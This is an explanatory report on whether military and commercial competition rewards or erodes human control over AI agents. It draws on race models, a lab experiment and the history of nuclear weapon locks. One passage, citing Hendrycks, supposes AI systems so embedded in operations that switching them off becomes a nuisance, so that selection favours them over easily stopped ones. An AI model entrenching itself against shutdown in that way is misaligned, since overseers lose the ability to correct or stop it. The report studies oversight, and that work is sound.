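# Controllability as a Competitive Advantage in Military and Commercial AI

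## What does the claim say, and what does it answer?

Controllability is people's ability to monitor an AI system and to correct or stop it. It has become a practical concern as companies and armed forces move from programs that advise a person to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, such as paying suppliers, changing software or working through the steps of a military plan. People who study AI disagree about how competition among these organisations will affect human control. Some expect competition to weaken it, since checking a machine takes time and rivals who skip the check finish sooner. Others think that commanders, customers and regulators reward AI that they can predict, steer and stop, in which case the more controllable system should often win.

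If control is a handicap, a company or country that keeps it is making a sacrifice, and will probably keep it only as long as its rivals do the same or somebody forces them all to. Companies and countries will keep control at least partly out of self-interest if it is an advantage.

### The competitive-necessity argument

The argument that rivalry forces actors to drop human control, because control costs speed, is the *competitive-necessity argument*. Its usual target is the *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a system cannot act until a person approves. At full strength it runs like this:

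1. Rivals gain from speed. Whoever fires first, or reprices first, takes something that the slower side may never get back.
2. Human approval takes time, and the delay costs more as the machines get faster.
3. So the side that keeps approval acts later than a rival who has dropped it, or hires more and more people to keep up.
4. Over repeated contests that side loses ground, or it drops approval to stop losing.
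5. Everybody can see step 4 coming, so each rival has a reason to drop approval early.

Nobody has to want less control for this to happen. (Formal race models make the trade-off exact, and also show what it depends on.)

Step 2 is easy to underrate. Suppose a system proposes 600 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take twenty people, or two hundred if next year's version is ten times faster. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes a more extreme case. If computer hardware runs a million times faster than neurons, which he considers a conservative figure, then each second of human thinking gives the machine the equivalent of 11 days to think.

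The faster machine does not have to decide well, either. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) quotes this question as an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states automate in turn, and all sides may end up fighting wars that move too fast for their leaders to manage. High-speed trading has caused a similar problem in financial markets, but regulators there could impose circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly. Scharre points out that rival states have no such regulator above them.

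Approval can also lapse because it seems unnecessary. Hendrycks imagines overseers who check an AI system's output carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and then stop checking for efficiency. Companies that keep checking lose out to their competitors.

A version of the argument is now official US policy. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its commanders in an AI strategy that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Under the strategy, a primary criterion for buying models is that the department can deploy the latest ones within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team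 Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department would treat barriers in areas such as test and evaluation as "operational risks".

### Three claims in reply

The reply that the market or the battlefield rewards control contains three claims about different people, though it is often stated as one. One of them could be true while the other two are false.

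A fast weapon is worth less to a commander if it is unpredictable, because a weapon that strays from its orders can hit its own side or widen a war that the government is trying to contain, and the commander has to answer for it. Scharre accepts this much, writing that militaries want systems they can trust and "effective control over their own forces". He also notes that they often accept equipment that is bulkier or harder to use in exchange for toughness. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated five months after the "speed wins" strategy, President Trump ordered national security agencies both to adopt AI faster and to ensure that every system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "does emphasize the right things about testing, steerability,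 and controllability".

A business that deploys an AI system pays for many of its mistakes in refunds, repairs and lost clients, so it should prefer a product that makes few mistakes and lets staff catch the rest. Vendors who can offer such a product then gain sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the company had designed its chatbot Claude "with safety and controllability in mind". He said many of its early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable. Amodei profits if people believe this claim. Three years later, Fortune (2026) credited Anthropic's safety-first position with reassuring corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors', but suggested that Amodei's constant talk of AI's risks might itself be part of a problem.

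Regulators can reward control even where commanders and customers would not. Some of the harm that AI does falls on people outside the transaction (an *externality*), and neither buyer nor seller has much reason to prevent it. Liability, licensing and compulsory safeguards shift the cost back to the firm, and a firm that already has good controls has less to fear from them. Under European law, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is insufficient when those actions are irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The agent then needs some means of real-time intervention, such as a prompt that asks a person to confirm a high-impact step. Making this third claim means conceding something to the competitive-necessity argument, because competition alone might well make control a disadvantage, and regulators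 have to change the incentives.

### Controllable systems and people who check them

The terms in this debate overlap, so it is useful that the White House memorandum defines four of them. The table pairs each one with an invented example of a surveillance drone that lacks the property.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11, paraphrased | A drone that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It loses its video link on one routine flight in ten |
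| Robustness | The system keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions | It flies well in clear air and gets lost in a dust storm |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it | Its operators want sharp images of a few sites, and it goes on photographing as many sites as possible |
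| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | Nobody can see where it is heading or call it back |

The definition of controllability doesn't mention stopping a system, though shutdown is the most obvious corrective action. It also doesn't specify who should control the system, but the memorandum has separate contract rules on that.

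A system can be reliable without being controllable. A missile may hit its assigned target every time even though no one can control it after launch. So a buyer who pays extra for a reliable system would not necessarily pay extra for a controllable one.

*Oversight* is a separate concept, which the memorandum mentions several times without defining. Here it means people actually checking a system and using their power to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. Oversight can also run over longer periods, as when a designer watches a model's performance drift over many tasks and then retrains it. In both cases, somebody has to pay for the person's time.

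Suppose a retailer buys an AI agent to set its prices. It insists on a full log of every change, a limit on discounts and a button that freezes all prices, because one runaway sale could wipe out a season's profit. It then assigns nobody to read the log, because that would cost a salary every month and the button will still be there if customers complain. The retailer wanted controllability and bought it, but nobody oversees the agent.

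Controllability makes oversight possible but does not ensure it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene, and a practical way to change what happens. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. A vendor can build the evidence and the means of intervention into a product, but the reviewer's employer has to provide the time and authority, and an employer in a hurry is likely to cut them.

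### What kinds of control cost

The competitive-necessity argument is strongest against keeping a *human in the loop*, because every action then has to wait for a person. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so ordinary operation isn't delayed. But the person has to notice trouble in time. There may be very little time to do so when defending ships and bases against incoming missiles, one of the few areas where Scharre thinks speed already makes automation necessary.

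Designers can also mix the two arrangements. An agent might need approval only for actions that nobody can undo, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a way to stop even those approvals from becoming a bottleneck. Software traces which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval, holds those back, and lets the agent carry on with the rest. The purpose is partly psychological, because organisations have an incentive to review less if review holds up everything. Circuit breakers involve people even less, since people choose the threshold in advance and no one reviews individual trades.

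Oversight takes staff time and causes delay. Separately, aligning the system itself may take extra money or make it worse at its job. This added cost or lost performance, compared with an unaligned system, is called the *alignment tax*. If an aligned assistant completes 90 tasks in the time that an unaligned one completes 100, the tax is a tenth of the output, and a vendor under pressure has a reason not to align its system. The tax is negative when alignment improves the product, as some people argue it does for AI assistants, and then the same pressure pushes the vendor towards alignment. A low alignment tax does not necessarily make oversight inexpensive. A well-aligned assistant could still need an expensive reviewer if a law requires one or if its users cannot confirm how well aligned it is.

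### Who holds which view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most optimistic account of market incentives. They predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI, mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They add that regulation can and should strengthen this incentive. Their leading example is self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

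Narayanan and Kapoor describe the human in the loop as an extreme form of oversight that, in most settings, either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to "a less safe solution". This is close to the competitive-necessity argument's prediction. They are confident instead in other methods, including auditing, monitoring and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so the claim about commanders needs support from other sources.

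Hendrycks takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Selection then favours traits that help a system spread, whether or not people like those traits. In one of his examples, one AI system is simple to switch off and another is so embedded in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. People are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second lasts. He accepts that there are some economic incentives to make models safer, but holds that the desire for performance outweighs them.

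Scharre rejects the phrase "AI arms race" because military spending on AI in 2021 was far too small to fit the usual definition, but he still expects competition to do damage. Besides the pressure to automate decisions in combat, he fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field systems before they have finished testing them. He cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash killing 19 US service members. But he also considers the military's desire for trustworthy systems a real check on this race, and he recommends that states strengthen that check through better testing, training, and agreements with their rivals.

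## When would competition reward control in theory?

A buyer choosing between an AI system with good controls and a faster one without them has to weigh the extra speed against the losses that control prevents. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run part of its business. Staff can monitor and stop one version. The other has no such controls, works faster, and earns the company 10 units more a year before counting failures. Each year the uncontrolled version has a 5% chance of a serious failure, against 1% for the controlled one, and a failure costs 500 units. Control therefore prevents an average loss of 20 units a year (4% of 500), twice the 10 units of earnings the company gives up.

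The company may still value control at less than 20. Part of the loss may fall on outsiders, so let *s* be the share that the company bears. The company may also underrate the danger, so let *q* be the fraction of the difference in risk that it perceives. At *q* = 0.5, for example, it thinks control lowers the chance of failure by two percentage points, when the true figure is four. Control is then worth 20 × *q* × *s* to the company, which keeps control if this value is more than 10.

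| Gain from dropping control | *s* | *q* | Value of control to the company | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 16 | Keeps control |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | Drops control |
| 40 | up to 1 | up to 1 | 20 at most | Drops control |

The company that perceives only half the risk hurts itself by mistake, giving up protection worth 16 for a gain of 10. Better information alone would change its decision. When the gain is 40, neither information nor liability would persuade the company to keep control, because speed is worth more than the entire expected loss. Dropping control is then the sensible choice for society too, unless a failure actually costs much more than 500.

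Now suppose the company has one rival in the same position. Both perceive the risk correctly and pay 80% of any loss, and dropping control gains a company 18, of which 15 is business taken from the other. If only one drops control, it comes out 2 ahead (18 minus 16) and its rival loses 15. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, so each gains 3 and loses 16, ending up 13 worse off than if both had kept control. Each still does better by dropping control whatever the other does, because it comes out 2 ahead if its rival keeps control and loses 13 instead of 15 if its rival drops it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

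### What the race models assume about disaster

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this kind of rivalry. The players are usually AI developers rather than buyers, and "safety" means any precaution that reduces speed or costs money, so the models apply to controllability only to the extent that it works like other precautions. The models also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong.

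Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, restates and extends its model. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

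When the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety *S*. The runner-up could narrowly overtake it by choosing safety *S* − Δ, for an expected payoff of *S* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *S*, where *e* is enmity. These payoffs are equal when *S* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader chooses anything safer, the runner-up overtakes it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The leader can choose full safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

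More teams raise the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

In this model, everyone shares the disaster equally, and the winner could lose everything. It takes the risk anyway because coming second is nearly as bad. Bova and colleagues therefore look at narrowing the gap between winning and losing by having firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. In the example above, suppose the firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining such a scheme, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

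*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption about harm. In its basic model, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Players develop AI either safely or unsafely over many rounds. Safe play costs something each round. Unsafe play is *v* times as fast but carries a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out the player's earnings. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

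Suppose the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. If everyone plays unsafe, they reach the prize *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They would all do better playing safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, but safe play spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). The 3 arises because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe player gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Added across both kinds of rival, and setting setbacks aside, the unsafe player has three times as much to win.

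If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would be better off safe. This suggests that making people bear the risks they take is not enough to prevent unsafe development, because these players already bear all of theirs. Han and colleagues got the same result when they spread the setback across the players.

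The length of the race matters more. When the final prize is so distant that each round's income outweighs it, safe players take over at the same 60% risk, along with players who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. But in the short race with a setback risk below 33%, everyone gains from unsafe development, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would then do harm.

### When safety sells

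In both of these models, a safer system is a slower one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets the strength of that trade-off vary. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster occurs, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss, whoever caused it.

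A number θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Jensen and colleagues call this the safety tax, which is close to what this report calls the alignment tax. They suggest that θ could be low or even negative where customers think a system performs well only if it is safe. Self-driving cars are an example, since few people would buy one that was fast but dangerous. Closely matched developers cut corners on safety when θ is high, but even they stay safe when it is low.

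Suppose cheaper computing lets a developer double the computing power it devotes to both safety and performance, and that each grows with the square root of the computing power used. If θ is 0.5, the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by about 16%, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety lowers it.

So whether competition favours control depends partly on whether customers experience control as part of good performance. Where they do not, Jensen and colleagues find that safety can come from weaker competition. A subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead of the rest brings the risk close to zero, because that developer no longer has to concentrate on performance, but a smaller subsidy can raise the risk.

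### Rivals who can watch each other

Developers in these models choose once or follow a fixed rule, but real companies can slow down, see what a rival does, and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that do this continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

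A firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up some growth. If both firms do so, each gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, because it loses ground to its rival as well. These two figures mark out what can happen, once the changing danger of a race is converted into a single constant rate:

- If the danger is below the lower figure, the firms race, and a promise to keep pace with safety collapses.
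- If it lies between the two, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what each expects from the other.
- If it is above the higher figure, restraint is still an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one of their simulations, the two figures are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This difference of under 2% is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would do better if both slowed down.

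Since a disaster would ruin both firms, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain here. Moderate danger may not be enough to slow either firm down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms use new models internally before releasing them, one firm can race unseen during that delay and build a lead that its rival discovers too late. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

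In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the risk could rise if teams knew more about their own positions. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Those teams can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win.

Even then, monitoring a rival closely does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection makes early stopping possible again.

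### How much of the race is about winning?

A developer may hurry because it wants its money sooner, because others bear part of the danger, or because it wants to beat its rivals. The economist Li Gan separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three labs during a "takeoff period". The period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain.

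Going slower gives safety research more time, which generally lowers the danger. Gan calculates how much another month's delay must cut total hazard (roughly, the danger added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept it. Impatience, modeled as an ordinary discount rate, accounts for 0.25%. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the required cut by 0.5 percentage points. Competition for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3%. If a rule delays every lab, the required cut is only 0.25%, because slowing down together doesn't change any lab's chance of winning.

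| Situation | Cut in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the danger they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule binds all the labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between these two cases. The motives multiply each other, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which motive is removed first. If the labs first have to count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it drops to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

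If only one lab slows to the common-rule level, its rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls only to 57%. Requiring labs to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. For this reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

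These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. Nobody has measured the 7.5%, which is the amount the contest must contribute for the scenario to be consistent. The model also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff, so the result would be the same even if customers paid a lot for control.

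### People playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of the safe/unsafe race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company and chose "safe" or "unsafe" every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player whose company was in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

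Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They played unsafe in about 56% of rounds in both groups, compared with 64% in a group added later with a maximum risk of 10%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, also did not predict unsafe play.

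The rival's previous move was a better predictor of what a player would do next. Among players who had played safe in the previous round, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe than the player who was ahead. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference was barely statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The rules also gave players who were behind little to lose by taking risks, since only winners could suffer a setback.

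The payoffs may explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. A large prize for a tiny lead rewards small breaches of safety, even when the penalty for constant recklessness is severe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. Playing one round unsafely is enough to win the whole prize and, even in the 90% group, carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units.

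The experiment therefore supports part of the competitive-necessity argument, because people tend to respond to unsafe play by playing unsafely themselves. It cannot show whether a market would reward safety, because the game had no customers who could prefer the safer company. The players were also members of the public with a few pounds at stake, and executives or generals may behave differently.

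### Ways to make control pay

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, examines the real incentives that such models simplify. According to Bova and colleagues' summary, it finds that AI firms may have legal and economic incentives to skimp on safety where meeting a standard is expensive, compares AI with several other industries, and expects that existing competition law will not be enough to regulate firms' behaviour. Markets, liability and regulation can each encourage safety instead, as the example company shows.

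Competition rewards control when buyers can tell a well-controlled product from a poorly controlled one, which brings *q* close to 1. This is difficult when failures are rare. At a 5% risk each year, about 60% of the companies using the uncontrolled agent would get through ten years without a serious failure, and many would conclude that they had never needed the controls. Independent tests and published accident records can help buyers tell the difference, but they don't protect people outside the transaction, since a buyer who perceives the risk perfectly may still ignore the part that falls on others.

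Liability makes the company pay for harm to others, which raises *s*, its share of the cost of a failure. This works less well if victims cannot prove what caused the harm or if the company cannot afford to compensate them. A company with assets of 100 can lose no more than 100 in a failure that costs 500, so *s* is at most 0.2 and control is worth at most 4 to the company. However strict the law is, the company will therefore drop control for a gain of 10.

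Regulation can change a company's choice before an accident happens. The company that perceives only half the risk values control at 8, so an expected fine of just over 2 a year for running the uncontrolled agent would be enough to make it choose control. If a rule binds all competitors, none of them loses business by keeping control. But the regulator has to know which controls matter and be able to check them. Rules also apply only within the regulator's jurisdiction, and Jensen and colleagues point out that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals.

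### Conditions to test

Together, the example and the models suggest four conditions under which competition should reward control. Strength in one cannot always make up for weakness in another. For instance, a company that perceives half the risk does no better than break even on control when it pays for the whole loss.

1. Buyers can see how controllable a system is before it fails. If they learn this only from accidents, a vendor gains little by offering better controls.
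2. Whoever decides to drop control pays for most of the harm that follows. Han and colleagues' results show that this may not be enough when the winner takes everything.
3. Dropping control brings only a modest gain in speed, and being slightly faster does not decide the whole contest. A company can then keep its controls and still have a business if a rival gets ahead.
4. The same parties deal with each other repeatedly and soon find out what the others have done. Customers can then leave a careless vendor, and rivals can hold back without giving someone else a secret lead.

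## Why did nuclear forces accept tight human control?

Nuclear forces are a good test of whether commanders value control, because a surprise attack could leave a government only minutes to respond, and an automatic response would be faster. Yet in the United States, only the president, or someone to whom he has delegated the power, can order a nuclear attack, and people have to carry out the order. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme".

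Civilians forced some nuclear controls on reluctant officers, but officers designed others themselves, usually because those controls let them do something that would otherwise have been too risky.

### The always/never dilemma

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always work when it orders their use and to never work otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook. Feaver calls it a dilemma because serving one aim can harm the other. If an enemy thought a well-planned first strike could prevent retaliation, it would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. Giving more officers the power to fire would weaken that reason, but one of them might then fire by mistake or without permission.

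If a weapon needs a code from headquarters, a thief cannot use it, but neither can a loyal crew whose radio has broken. Feaver describes the crew's weapon as failing "impotent" rather than merely failing safe.

The "never" side has numerical standards. Until a US warhead receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident. Each firing system contains two independent switches called strong links. One responds to the motion of an actual flight, and the other responds only to a coded signal of human intent. Designers may not store that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

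Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than conventional ones. An arsenal could be reliable and safe from accidents even if a general, rather than a civilian, decided whether to use it.

### Bombers that turn back

The term *positive control* has almost opposite meanings. In one common usage, it means ensuring that crews can fire when the president orders it, while *negative control* means preventing them from firing when he has not. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin follows this usage in his online history of nuclear weapon locks, describing the locks as negative control. But he also quotes a general who described the years before the locks as the days "before we had real positive control".

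Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's long-range bombers, had a rule it called "positive control." Bombers on alert could take off and head for their targets, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to proceed. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew that received the order still had to check it with its base. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes a version of the rule from late 1958, in which B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew continuously over Canada and Greenland for three months, holding their orbits unless a "go-code" arrived. Here, positive control means that people use a weapon only on an affirmative, authenticated human order.

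The Air Force wanted the rule because it made faster launches possible. In *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a 1958 document that the State Department later published, the head of the Air Force complained to the Joint Chiefs of Staff about poor early warning and slow decisions. He expected future radars to report false targets. Nobody would want to fire missiles on such a warning because they could not be recalled, but bombers could take off at once and return if the alarm was false. He had therefore instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency.

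This made attacks less reliable. In tests, the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft, so about five of every 100 bombers ordered to attack would have turned back by mistake. He expected better communications to raise the figure to nearly 100%. He also claimed that launching on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". That was an overstatement, because Soviet radar operators could have mistaken the bombers for a real attack, and any flight with nuclear weapons could end in an accident. In 1961, a B-52 carrying two large bombs crashed in North Carolina, and according to Bellovin, the impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of them.

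Still, the memorandum identifies a real military benefit of control. Commanders can act sooner on doubtful information if they can still undo the action.

### How a permissive action link works

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock, in or attached to a nuclear weapon, that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The weapon can sit at a forward base with a trained crew while a distant headquarters holds the code. If the president orders an attack, the headquarters sends the code, the crew enters it, and arming can continue.

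The first locks had three-digit combinations, and later electromechanical ones took four digits. Somebody entering one code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 28 hours. Trying every six-digit code would take almost four months, but a thief might have that long. Some later links therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Others accept several codes, so a headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked, or let crews practise with a code that unlocks nothing.

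A thief could also try to rewire the weapon, which would have been fairly easy at first because engineers had simply attached the locks to the electrical circuits. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, began designing a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. In a 1987 history that Bellovin quotes, Stein and Feaver reported the belief that even a thief with full drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not cause a nuclear explosion without the code.

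Crews of US land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers all now need a code from outside to fire, although the lock may be in the launch system rather than the warhead. For a long time, the navy did not use permissive action links at sea, because a submarine was unlikely to be captured and a code might not reach it. Instead, a launch required several keys and most of the crew to take part.

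### Who wanted the locks?

Around 1960, inspectors visited American nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe. At a German airfield, they asked a lone 18-year-old American sentry what he would do if the foreign pilot of a nuclear-armed aircraft suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

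Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned the legality of loading U.S. nuclear weapons on allied aircraft and asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of them, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of a National Security Archive collection. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies, and engineers began a crash programme to develop locks for the weapons.

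The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. Officials renamed the locks, originally called "prescribed action links", hoping the new name would sound less restrictive to the military.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of US forces. The order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner thought that the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without permission in a crisis. The locks could not yet guarantee that weapons would be useless to an enemy who seized them. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to take until August 1964.

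Wiesner also addressed the fear that the code would not arrive. Any level of command could hold it, even the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then ready it as quickly as before. This flexibility made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant they would change little if presidents left the codes with local officers.

Bellovin writes that the military long resisted the locks, called permissive action links, but eventually accepted them because they gave it more freedom. In a crisis, commanders could spread weapons across many sites, where they were harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. Installation was slow. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) were in armed conflict, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Completing the installation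 took another two years.

By the 1990s, Pentagon rules for allied units relied much less on the sentry. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) requires American custodians to keep the weapons, even in war, until valid orders arrive through both US and NATO channels.

The history of nuclear weapon locks does not support the idea that the military insisted on them. Feaver gives some of the credit for the locks to "far-seeing congressional advocates". Some officers resisted them because they were responsible for making sure that the weapons would fire, and a missing code could prevent that.

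### The dispute over eight zeros

The Defense Department moved more slowly to put locks, called permissive links, on its missiles at home. In August 1963, according to its memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman*, it postponed a decision on links for Minuteman, a land-based nuclear missile, until it had considered a feasibility study.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

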